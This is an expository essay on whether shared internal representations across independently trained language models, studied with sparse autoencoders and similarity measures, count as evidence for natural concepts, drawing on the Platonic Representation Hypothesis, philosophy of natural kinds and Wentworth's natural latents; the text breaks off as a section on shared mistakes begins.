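# Shared Representations Across Independently Trained Language Models as Evidence for Natural Concepts

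## What it means for two language models to share a concept

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Researchers who look inside models trained on different collections and with different designs often find that the models organise text in similar ways. Some researchers take this similarity as evidence about the world. They argue that if separately trained models all group cats with dogs and apart from cars, the grouping probably belongs to the subject matter, and any capable learner would arrive at it. A concept that follows real divisions in the world, and is not merely a product of one learner, dataset or interest, is called a natural concept.

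The best-known statement of the idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (PRH), from the 2024 paper of that name by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Researchers still disagree about it. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, says half his colleagues find the hypothesis obvious and half find it obviously wrong. They probably disagree partly because "these models share a concept" can mean several things, which are easy to confuse without some idea of what a concept could be inside a network.

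### Representations and features

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer consists of many small units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. This vector is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a representation for every token at every layer, so reporting a single representation of a sentence requires choosing a layer and either one token or an average over tokens.

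Within one model, vectors that point in similar directions usually represent similar content. In an example from Quanta Magazine, the vector for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses". Particular directions can also represent content. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" produces roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction in the space represented gender.

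A feature is a direction in a model's representation space that is active when a particular kind of content is present. In this view, a representation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and each weight gives the strength of one feature on the current input. The term is loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues worked with three candidate definitions and found none that satisfied them.

### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

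Comparing models is much harder because many neurons, though not all, stand for more than one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers looked for a subtle property shared by cats and cars that might explain this, and found none. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives a sense of the scale by reporting that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, only 5,203 captured more than half of the neuron's variation.

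The leading account of these mixed neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these to give each feature its own direction, with some interference between them. Interference does little harm if the features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features were made rarer, it began to store the others too, in directions that were not at right angles. Olah and colleagues found something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the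 next spreads "car" across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom share a patch of an image, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

A neuron can respond to a mix of contexts even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the network must guess among the other three whenever the neuron is silent, and the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training on prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though no directions are crowded together.

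### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

If features are directions and neurons are mixtures of them, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's representations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder computes the strength of each feature, and a decoder rebuilds the representation from those strengths. Write x for the original representation, f for the list of feature strengths and x̂ for the rebuilt version. In slightly simplified notation, the SAE of Bricken and colleagues is

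f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector f has one entry per dictionary feature, and most entries are zero for any one input. Each column of D is a unit vector in the model's activation space that gives the direction of one feature. If only features 17 and 902 are active on a token, with strengths 3 and 0.5, then x̂ is b plus 3 times column 17 of D plus 0.5 times column 902.

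Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible on average over a large sample of representations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each representation from few features. Researchers choose the dictionary size and λ, which sets the relative weight of the two terms. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples.

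These choices affect which features an SAE finds. As the dictionary grows, a single feature tends to split into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, became three features for different kinds of base64 string. Bricken and colleagues concede that there may be no correct number of features, and they remain agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. So a "shared feature" is usually an entry in one SAE's dictionary that resembles an entry in another's, and each entry depends on the SAE's training as well as on the model it describes.

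### Why the raw numbers cannot be compared

Take two imaginary models that each represent a word with two numbers.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| dog | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| car | (−1, 4) | (−4, −1) |

Model B is Model A rotated by a quarter turn, so every relation among the three words is the same. In both models, cat and dog are 1 unit apart, cat and car about 5.8, and dog and car about 5.4. Comparing the models' numbers directly hides this. The two arrows for "cat" are at right angles, as if the models had nothing in common, and Model B's numbers for "cat" are exactly Model A's numbers for "car".

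Rotating a network's representations need not change its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can transform a network's word vectors and build the reverse transformation into the weights applied to them. The model then behaves identically, though the individual coordinates of its word vectors are totally different. So two training runs can easily end up with different orientations.

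In real networks, some layers do have special axes. If a layer applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, an arbitrary rotation would change the computation. The order of the neurons is still arbitrary, because shuffling them and reordering their outgoing weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged. The main internal channel of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has no special axes in theory. In practice some coordinates do stand out, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

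Researchers get around the problem in two ways. They can compare relations instead of coordinates, by measuring how similar each pair of words in a list is inside each model and then checking how well the two sets of similarities agree. The AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Or they can use an alignment method, which matches the two models' representations or features, and compare the matches. SAE features need an alignment method because each dictionary lists its features in an arbitrary order, and some features may have no match in the other dictionary.

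### From vision networks to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) studied this question in image-recognition networks before today's language models existed. In *Convergent Learning*, they trained four networks of the same design on the same pictures, varying only the random starting point (the seed). All four were between 58.6% and 58.9% accurate. For each neuron in one network, they then found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5, compared with 92% in the fourth layer.

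Some neurons with no single match in the other network corresponded to a small group of neurons there. In the second layer, two or three neurons from one network together predicted a neuron in the other about as well as the whole layer did. (In deeper layers, even the whole layer predicted poorly, and the researchers could not say why.) They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but divide them among neurons differently. One network might have six neurons for human faces and the other five, leaving one neuron without a match although both networks represent faces.

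In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a small learned adapter, and found that this could work when the networks were trained on different image collections. Huh and colleagues count this result, and much similar later work, as early evidence of convergence.

Olah and colleagues generalized the idea into universality, the claim that different models learn the same or corresponding features. They had found curve detectors in four vision networks, and also detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, which they had not expected to find in any network. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and noted that correlation may not distinguish a fur texture detector from a dog body detector, since both would be active on much the same pictures. Bricken and colleagues tested universality in language models using SAEs.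 They trained two small models that differed only in seed, and matched each feature in the first model's dictionary to the closest one in the second's. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. They called this the most minimal form of universality one could hope for, since the two models had the same design and data.

The PRH went further by covering models with different designs and different data, and by proposing that they agree because they are all models of the same world.

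### Three claims under one name

A sentence such as "language models converge on the same concepts" can assert any of the following.

1. The models' similarity scores are high. Over some set of inputs, the pattern of similarities in one model agrees with the pattern in the other.
2. The models have corresponding features. Particular components of one model pair off with particular components of the other.
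3. The shared features are natural concepts. The models agree because the world is divided that way.

Writers easily confuse these claims. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) open with the hypothesis that models converge on similar "concept representations". They cite the PRH for it, although Huh and colleagues compared patterns of similarity and did not match individual concepts. Lan and colleagues are more careful later, when they separate "analogous" features, which correspond across models, from "true" features, the ground truth that models might be approaching, and say that they measure only the analogous kind. In the course notes *Universality*, Yao and Feucht (2024) distinguish the first two claims by contrasting the PRH with the "Rosetta neurons" that Dravid and colleagues reported in 2023,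 which are individual neurons in different vision models that respond to the same patterns.

None of these claims implies the next. The vision networks that Li and colleagues studied shared subspaces but did not have matching neurons, so networks can have similar overall geometry and still be made of different parts. Two models could also share a few hundred features exactly and differ in everything else, in which case their overall similarity score might be low.

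Corresponding features in two models need not be natural concepts. One of the best-matched pairs in the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.98, is active on "pone", the abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes. The match is real, but the obvious explanation is that both models learned from the same text collection, which is full of scientific papers. Huh and colleagues hypothesize both that strong models all represent the world alike and that what they have in common reflects the reality behind the data. Even good evidence for the first claim leaves the second open.

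Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Someone who wants to get from a reported similarity to a conclusion about natural concepts has to go through roughly these steps:

1. Decide which of the three claims the report makes, and what "natural" would have to mean for it to be true.
2. Find out what the models had in common besides the world, such as data, design or ancestry.
3. Check the similarity score against a null baseline, the score that the same measure gives to representations that have nothing to do with each other.
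4. See whether the agreement extends to fine distinctions or stops at broad categories.
5. Look for individual features that correspond, and count the ones that do not.
6. Rule out that the alignment method would have produced the match anyway.
7. Intervene on the shared feature in each model and see whether it has the same effect on the output.
8. Weigh the shared features against the model-specific ones, those with no counterpart found in the models compared.

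## What would make a concept natural, and why learners might agree on it

Whether models share natural concepts depends on what makes a concept natural, which philosophers have long debated, usually under the name of natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind much as one would define a natural concept, as a grouping that comes from the way the world is organised and not from what people want or do. This leaves open what that organisation is. The main answers lead to different expectations about learners with different histories, so the same agreement between two models can be good evidence of natural concepts on one account and almost no evidence on another.

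### Grue, and why the data cannot choose

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" to show that observation does little to settle which groupings a learner should use. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first examined from 2100 onward.

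We cannot rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (the same definition with the colours swapped) would define green as "grue if examined before 2100, otherwise bleen", and would think green the contrived one. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions. If he is right, learners with different histories of prediction could end up with different good groupings, and learners who inherit the same written record should inherit its groupings.

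Language models face the same problem as the emerald examiner. All their training text comes from before some cut-off, and endless grue-like groupings fit that text as well as the familiar ones do. If two models both group things by green rather than grue, they must have something in common besides their observations, such as a preference for certain kinds of grouping. Their agreement alone does not show that this preference suits the world.

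### Quine on similarity

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine connected grue to Carl Hempel's raven puzzle. A black raven seems to confirm that all ravens are black. That law is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf ought to confirm it too. Quine related both puzzles to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". People generalise about green emeralds and black ravens because they start out with a sense of which things are alike.

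Quine thought that learning would be impossible without a sense of similarity. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of a red circle, a pink ellipse and a blue triangle. Someone who has learned a response to the red circle will extend it to the ellipse sooner than to the triangle. A learner who found everything equally similar could not extend any response. Our sense of similarity is probably reliable, up to a point, because natural selection favoured creatures whose expectations came true. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine adds that a person's system of kinds changes with maturity and "even turns multiple", and that science eventually replaces the animal sense of similarity with standards that depend on its theories.

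On this account, people agree about cats and dogs partly because they share ancestors. Neural networks do not share those ancestors, but they learn from text by people who do, so on Quine's view we should expect language models to agree on everyday categories whether or not the categories are objective. A learner with no such connection to humans should agree with them only as far as predicting well requires. In a note that Hubálek (2025) quotes, Quine writes, "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds." The note is terse and also describes similarity as something people project on the world, but if the quoted sentence is taken at face value, two models could agree about which things are more alike than others and still draw their category borders in different places, without either being mistaken.

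### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis gave the most uncompromising account of objective naturalness. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) counts any class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property. Any two objects then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing a property does nothing to make them alike. To account for resemblance, Lewis singles out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and the natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause.

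Naturalness comes in degrees. Unit electric charge ranks very high. Being metallic is not perfectly natural, but it may still count as natural because metals have a close family of more basic properties. Grue ranks well below green. Lewis also compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of assorted matter always a few steps behind him. The density and the chemical elements change abruptly at Bruce's edge, while nothing in particular changes at the edge of the chunk.

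Lewis explicitly rejects the idea that some properties are more natural because people's thoughts happen to involve them. So for him, whether learners agree on a concept does not determine whether it is natural. To derive a prediction about models from his account, one has to add the claim that learners who predict well must keep track of causally relevant properties. That claim is plausible, but Lewis does not make it.

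Lewis gives a reason for caution about the labels that researchers put on features. He argues that if we interpret a person's beliefs using only the causes and effects of their mental states, absurd interpretations will fit as well as sensible ones, because an error in one place can make up for an error in another. The interpreter can rule out the absurd ones only by presuming that people believe things are green, not grue. Much the same seems to apply to a feature inside a network. A feature that is active on green things in every available text is equally active on grue things, so a researcher who labels it "green" has made the same presumption. If researchers label features in two models this way, some of the naturalness of the shared label comes from the researchers. This does not affect a measured correlation between the two features, which needs no labels.

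### Clusters, mechanisms and purposes

For the philosopher Richard Boyd, a natural kind is a cluster of properties plus the mechanisms that make them occur together. In cats, for example, whiskers, retractable claws, fur and purring occur together far more often than they would by chance, because common descent and shared development keep producing the combination. A bald cat that never purrs is still a cat, because no single property is essential.

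Of all these accounts, Boyd's gives the clearest reason to expect agreement between learners with different histories. Suppose one learner reads mostly veterinary manuals and another mostly children's books. They encounter different properties from the cluster, but each property predicts the others, so both learners benefit from forming the same category. They may still disagree about borderline cases such as hybrids, where the mechanism does not clearly determine the category.

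Other philosophers doubt that there is one privileged set of kinds. Goodman preferred to speak of kinds that are relevant to some purpose. Hacking (2007) stresses that this does not make kinds arbitrary, because facts about nature may make a class relevant to a community. But he notes that biologists can ask whether to classify by form and function or by evolutionary history. A dolphin goes with sharks by form but with hippos by ancestry. On this view, learners with the same purpose should agree, while learners with different purposes can disagree without either being wrong. All language models are first trained for the same purpose, to predict what people write.

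### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, proposed a version of the idea that researchers could in principle test. In the post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he splits it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
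- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth's examples explain why small summaries might suffice. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, even a tiny uncertainty about where they started soon makes their individual positions unpredictable. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed, so these are all an observer can usefully know later on. A gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. The speed of a sled could depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but controlling perhaps a dozen is enough to make the speed consistent.

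Each claim needs its own experiment. To test abstractability, Wentworth proposed simulating a physical system in detail and checking whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional. To test human-compatibility, researchers would check whether people recognise the resulting summaries. To test convergence, they would train learners in an environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the learners. Wentworth acknowledged when he wrote the post that researchers lacked the tools for these tests.

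Comparing language models provides evidence mainly about convergence, and even there it is a poor substitute for the experiment he described, because nobody knows in advance which abstractions the text contains. The training data also consist of human descriptions that already use human concepts, so we cannot tell whether a model trained on millions of sentences about gears and cats would have formed those concepts on its own.

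The convergence claim may also not cover every learner. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested that any theorem might need conditions on the learner's training objective and built-in biases. As an example, the commenter said that deep networks seem less likely than human perception to treat slightly different inputs alike, so tiny changes to an image can change their answer.

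### Natural latents

Wentworth later worked on the mathematics with David Lorell. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they ask when a learner can be sure that its concept can be translated into another learner's terms. They model a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over two parts of the observed system, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

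Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that the two parts are independent once Λ is known, so one part then gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. It can be estimated accurately from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the state of a distant one. Real cases are almost always approximate, so the researchers also define an approximate version of redundancy, which requires the average uncertainty about Λ after seeing one part to be small. They measure this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

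Their basic theorem is that if a latent Λ satisfies mediation and another latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. An information-theoretic argument, the approach that *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also takes, shows why. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Λ′ can be computed from either one alone, and the two results always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if they are constant, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′.

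### A coin and two batches of flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the majority result of the first batch.

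Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent for any given bias. Redundancy nearly holds, because the first batch determines the first majority and the second batch usually has the same one. The two are likely to differ only if the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful coins are those with a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53, about 6% of the possibilities. For those coins, Carol has roughly one bit of uncertainty about the first majority after seeing the second batch, and for the others she has almost none. The average is about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

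In the approximate version of the theorem, the error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So someone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first batch.

The majority result is not a natural latent, because knowing it does not make the batches independent. If Carol knows only that heads won, she should still expect about 900 heads in the second batch if the first had 900, and about 550 if the first had 550. Knowing the bias does make the batches independent, but 1,000 flips never reveal it exactly. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes it easier to recover but leaves some dependence between the batches. One can get at best an approximate natural latent, which is how Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die over two batches of 500 rolls.

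### What the translation theorem assumes

The theorem about translation has two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. It rests on these assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation, so that it fully explains how the two parts are related.

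Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, so hers is a function of his by the basic theorem. Conversely, suppose Alice can be sure. Bob could use the whole first batch of flips, X₁, as his latent, since X₁ trivially explains everything it has in common with X₂. He could also use the whole second batch, X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

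The theorem shows when concepts must be translatable, but it supports only limited conclusions about language models. It assumes that the agents assign the same probabilities to observations, and two models trained on different text do not. The approximate versions relax the mediation and redundancy conditions but keep this assumption. Being "a function of" Bob's latent is also a weak relation. Alice's concept could be recoverable from Bob's network only through a very complicated calculation. Bob would then have no single direction for it, and a sparse autoencoder would find no matching feature.

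Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ satisfy some fixed constraint and are otherwise independent. Even when one exists, the theorem does not imply that learners will use it, but Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the relation between the parts, so a learner that can carry forward only a little information has reason to keep it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which should suit a learner that cannot rely on any one input. The empirical evidence they cite for convergence includes the paper by Huh and colleagues, so their argument is not independent support for the PRH.

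Statisticians have long worried about treating latent variables as real things. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's warning that if "verbal ability" is whatever certain tests have in common, the term is only shorthand for the correlations between those tests. Natural latents are less vulnerable to this objection than most latent variables because the conditions on them are so strict, but they are still defined over a particular set of observations. For a language model, those observations are text. Either half of a journal article will reveal the journal's citation style, so a natural latent over the two halves would have to capture that style.

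### Why strong models might converge

Huh and colleagues approach the question from the side of training. They suggest three pressures that should push neural networks towards the same representation.

Training on more tasks should push learners toward similar representations, because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. Each new task or piece of data rules out some candidates, and those that remain should be increasingly alike. Predicting text already involves many tasks, since the next word may depend on grammar, arithmetic or the plot of a novel. Researchers can test whether more tasks lead to more similar representations by training otherwise identical networks on different numbers of tasks.

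The capacity argument is that larger networks are more likely to learn the same representation. Suppose there is one best representation for a given training objective. Two small networks may both be unable to express it, and will then learn different, worse ones. Larger networks can express more, so they are more likely to reach the optimum. This assumes that there is a single optimum and, for networks with different objectives, that the objectives have similar optima.

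Neither argument is enough, as Huh and colleagues recognise, because networks can behave identically on their training data but represent it differently internally. A network with billions of parameters could easily detect dogs in an extremely complicated way. Their answer is that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, and that this bias grows stronger with size, which leaves fewer solutions open to large networks.

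The bias towards simplicity is the weakest link between convergence and naturalness because it belongs to the learners, like the innate flair for natural kinds that Quine attributed to humans. Networks with the same bias will agree on green over grue whether or not the bias suits the world. Huh and colleagues suppose that the fundamental laws of nature are simple, as many scientists believe. Even if that is true, it is not obvious that this simplicity extends to categories like cats, or that what is simple for a neural network is simple in nature.

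Huh and colleagues also limit the claim to systems that must do well at many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures, or only keeps a car in its lane, may do best with a shortcut that has little to do with reality. This fits the view that kinds depend on purposes, though a sufficiently general purpose might leave only one good set of kinds.

### Learning what occurs together

They support the hypothesis with a mathematical result about an idealised world. In this world, reality is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of data, such as images or words, records every event in its own form. The recording is a bijection, meaning every event has exactly one record and no two events share one.

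Now take a learner that sees pairs of records and has to decide whether the two occurred close together in time or were drawn at random. Learners of this sort are called contrastive. Suppose thunder and lightning each make up 1% of records. If they were unrelated, they would form 0.01% of the nearby pairs. Suppose they actually form 0.5%. The pair is then 50 times as common among nearby pairs as among random ones, so if the learner sees equal numbers of both, the odds that a thunder-lightning pair is a nearby one are 50 to 1. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

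PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

For thunder and lightning it is log 50, or about 3.9. It is zero for things that occur together as often as they would by chance, and negative for things that occur together less often.

The learner gives each record a vector and bases its decision on the inner product of the two vectors. Training pushes the inner product towards the logarithm of the odds. Huh and colleagues show that, if the world is smooth enough, the inner products can match the PMI exactly for every pair, apart from a constant. The learner ends up with a table of similarities (a kernel) that records how often things occur together compared with chance.

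A bijection only renames the events, so it does not change any of these probabilities. If lightning and thunder each have exactly one picture and one word, their pictures occur together exactly as often as their words do. A contrastive learner trained on images and another trained on text must therefore arrive at the same table of similarities. Their vectors can still differ by a rotation and their features need not match, so the result supports convergence only in patterns of similarity.

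It also does not directly cover ordinary language models, which learn by predicting the next token rather than contrastively. Huh and colleagues cite other work in which predictive learners pick up similar co-occurrence relations, and they present their derivation as one possible account of the shared representation.

### When records lose information

The result assumes that text and images are bijections of events, which real text and images are not. Huh and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A written description leaves out much of the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photograph.

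To see the effect of this loss, suppose beagles and poodles are equally common, but beagles occur with hunting four times as often as chance and poodles only a fifth as often as chance. A learner that sees photographs can distinguish the breeds, and its PMI values with hunting are log 4 (about 1.4) for beagles and log 0.2 (about −1.6) for poodles. If the captions call both breeds "dog", the learner that reads them gets a single value, log 2.1 (about 0.7), which is wrong for each breed. The two learners then have different PMI tables, and more training will not make them match.

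A second learner that reads different captions by equally careless writers will also arrive at 0.7. The two learners agree perfectly, but neither has learned the distinction that exists in the kennel. This is the more worrying case for anyone comparing language models, because a shared loss of information can produce agreement just as well as a shared grasp of the world.

Huh and colleagues propose a weaker version of their hypothesis for such cases, in which two representations align only up to a ceiling set by the information their inputs share and by the capacity of each model. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image captions to various lengths, and found that language models' representations aligned better with those of vision models when the captions were more detailed. This is what one would expect if missing information limits alignment, but it does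 not show how far alignment would rise with perfect captions. In their main comparison of language and vision models, alignment reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many nearest neighbours two models have in common. They left open whether the gap between this score and 1 was noise or a real difference.

### Structure in the world and structure in the data

The beagle example is one case of a general problem. A learner's PMI table describes the data, and people choose what the data record and how. News reports cover plane crashes far more thoroughly than car crashes, so "plane" and "crash" are probably more strongly associated in print than planes and crashes are in reality. Other regularities, such as the "pone" of the citation codes, have hardly anything to do with the subject matter. Models trained on overlapping collections of text can agree on all of these, so a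 high similarity score does not distinguish them from real divisions in the world.

Agreement between text and images should be better evidence, since images contain no citation codes. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours. In a later case study, Huh and colleagues computed colour similarities from how often colours occur together in a standard collection of small photographs, and got roughly the same arrangement. Quirks of text can't easily explain why two such different kinds of data led to the same structure.

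But both the image data and the text data come from people, and the structure they share is that of human colour perception. Cameras imitate the human eye, and people choose what to photograph. Quine treated colour similarity as a typical part of the animal sense of likeness that science later moves beyond. Lewis thought it unlikely that colours were genuine universals, the basic properties that he and the philosopher D. M. Armstrong had in mind when they looked for the natural divisions in reality. So the colour result is good evidence that image and text data share a structure, but much weaker evidence that this structure would matter to a learner with different eyes.

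Huh and colleagues also mention, in a footnote, the view that the joint distribution of observations is itself the Platonic reality, with no further state of the world behind it. On this view there would be no gap between data and world, so a model of the statistics would be a model of reality almost by definition. But the shared concepts would no longer have to be natural in the sense that Lewis or Boyd intended.

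## Choosing models whose agreement would be informative

Agreement between two models is evidence about the world only if they could easily have disagreed. Two copies of the same model always agree, so their agreement is uninformative. The ideal pair would have nothing in common except the world they describe, but no such pair of language models exists, because all of them learn from text that people wrote. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and a similarity score means little without knowing how independent the models are.

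### A ladder of independence

The table lists the usual comparisons roughly from least to most independent. A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary.

| The models differ in | Explanation of agreement this removes | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | an accident of one starting point | text, tokenizer, design, next-word objective |
| Size | the limits of one particular capacity | text, tokenizer, objective, most of the design |
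| Version, within one laboratory | some details of one training run | much of the text, often the tokenizer, sometimes the earlier model's weights or output |
| Laboratory | one company's private data and methods | public web text, objective, text that other models wrote |
| Architecture | the built-in biases of one design | text, objective, general training method |
| Training text | the quirks of one collection | objective, human authorship, habits common to all writing |
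| Kind of data, such as text and images | the conventions of writing | human choices about what to record, human senses, captions |

Copies of a single model, which differ only in the random sampling of their text, are below the first rung. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten such copies trading in a prediction market have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

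Comparing models that differ only in their random seed can show that a feature is not an accident of one training run, but little more. Bricken and colleagues made this kind of comparison between two small models. Comparing models of different sizes adds only a little, because a laboratory that releases a model family in several sizes normally trains them all on the same text with the same tokenizer.

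Model names are a poor guide to whether two models are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Two Llama models from Meta with different version numbers did so 97% of the time, which is consistent with Meta having built the newer, image-capable model on a related text-only one. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that these two models are related, but an overlap that large suggests a common origin. Anyone relying on company names would have counted them as independent.

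Models with different architectures still have much of their design in common if both are transformers, as they usually are. Comparing a transformer with a network of another design would remove more of that similarity. Separate text collections also overlap in content, since encyclopedias, newspapers and textbooks repeat one another, and people wrote all of them. Images differ more from text, but many vision models learn from pictures paired with captions, so they also learn from human text.

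Models from different laboratories may have been trained on nearly the same web pages. Agreement between two models from one laboratory might well be better evidence for natural concepts if the researchers trained them on entirely different collections of text.

### Common text and copied models

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot directly measure how much the data behind two commercial models overlaps. Many developers start from the same public web archives, such as Common Crawl. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of how models forecast events, lists three likely reasons why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make similar errors: shared web text, similar designs, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly.

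Models can also learn from each other. Web pages now contain a great deal of text written by chatbots, and a model trained on recent pages learns from that text even if its developer didn't intend it. Some developers do this deliberately through distillation, training a "student" model to reproduce the output of a "teacher". If two students from different companies had the same teacher, a concept they share may simply have come from the teacher.

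Models' training histories are mostly hidden, so researchers have to infer dependence between models from their behaviour. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting companies, model families or parameters may overstate the diversity of a set of models, and that an audit should estimate how the models are related from their behaviour.

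### Shared mistakes

Teachers who suspect copying compare the wrong answers, because two students who both know the material will give the same right answers anyway. Likewise, the truth explains why two models both answer that Paris is the capital of France, but a shared false answer must have another explanation.

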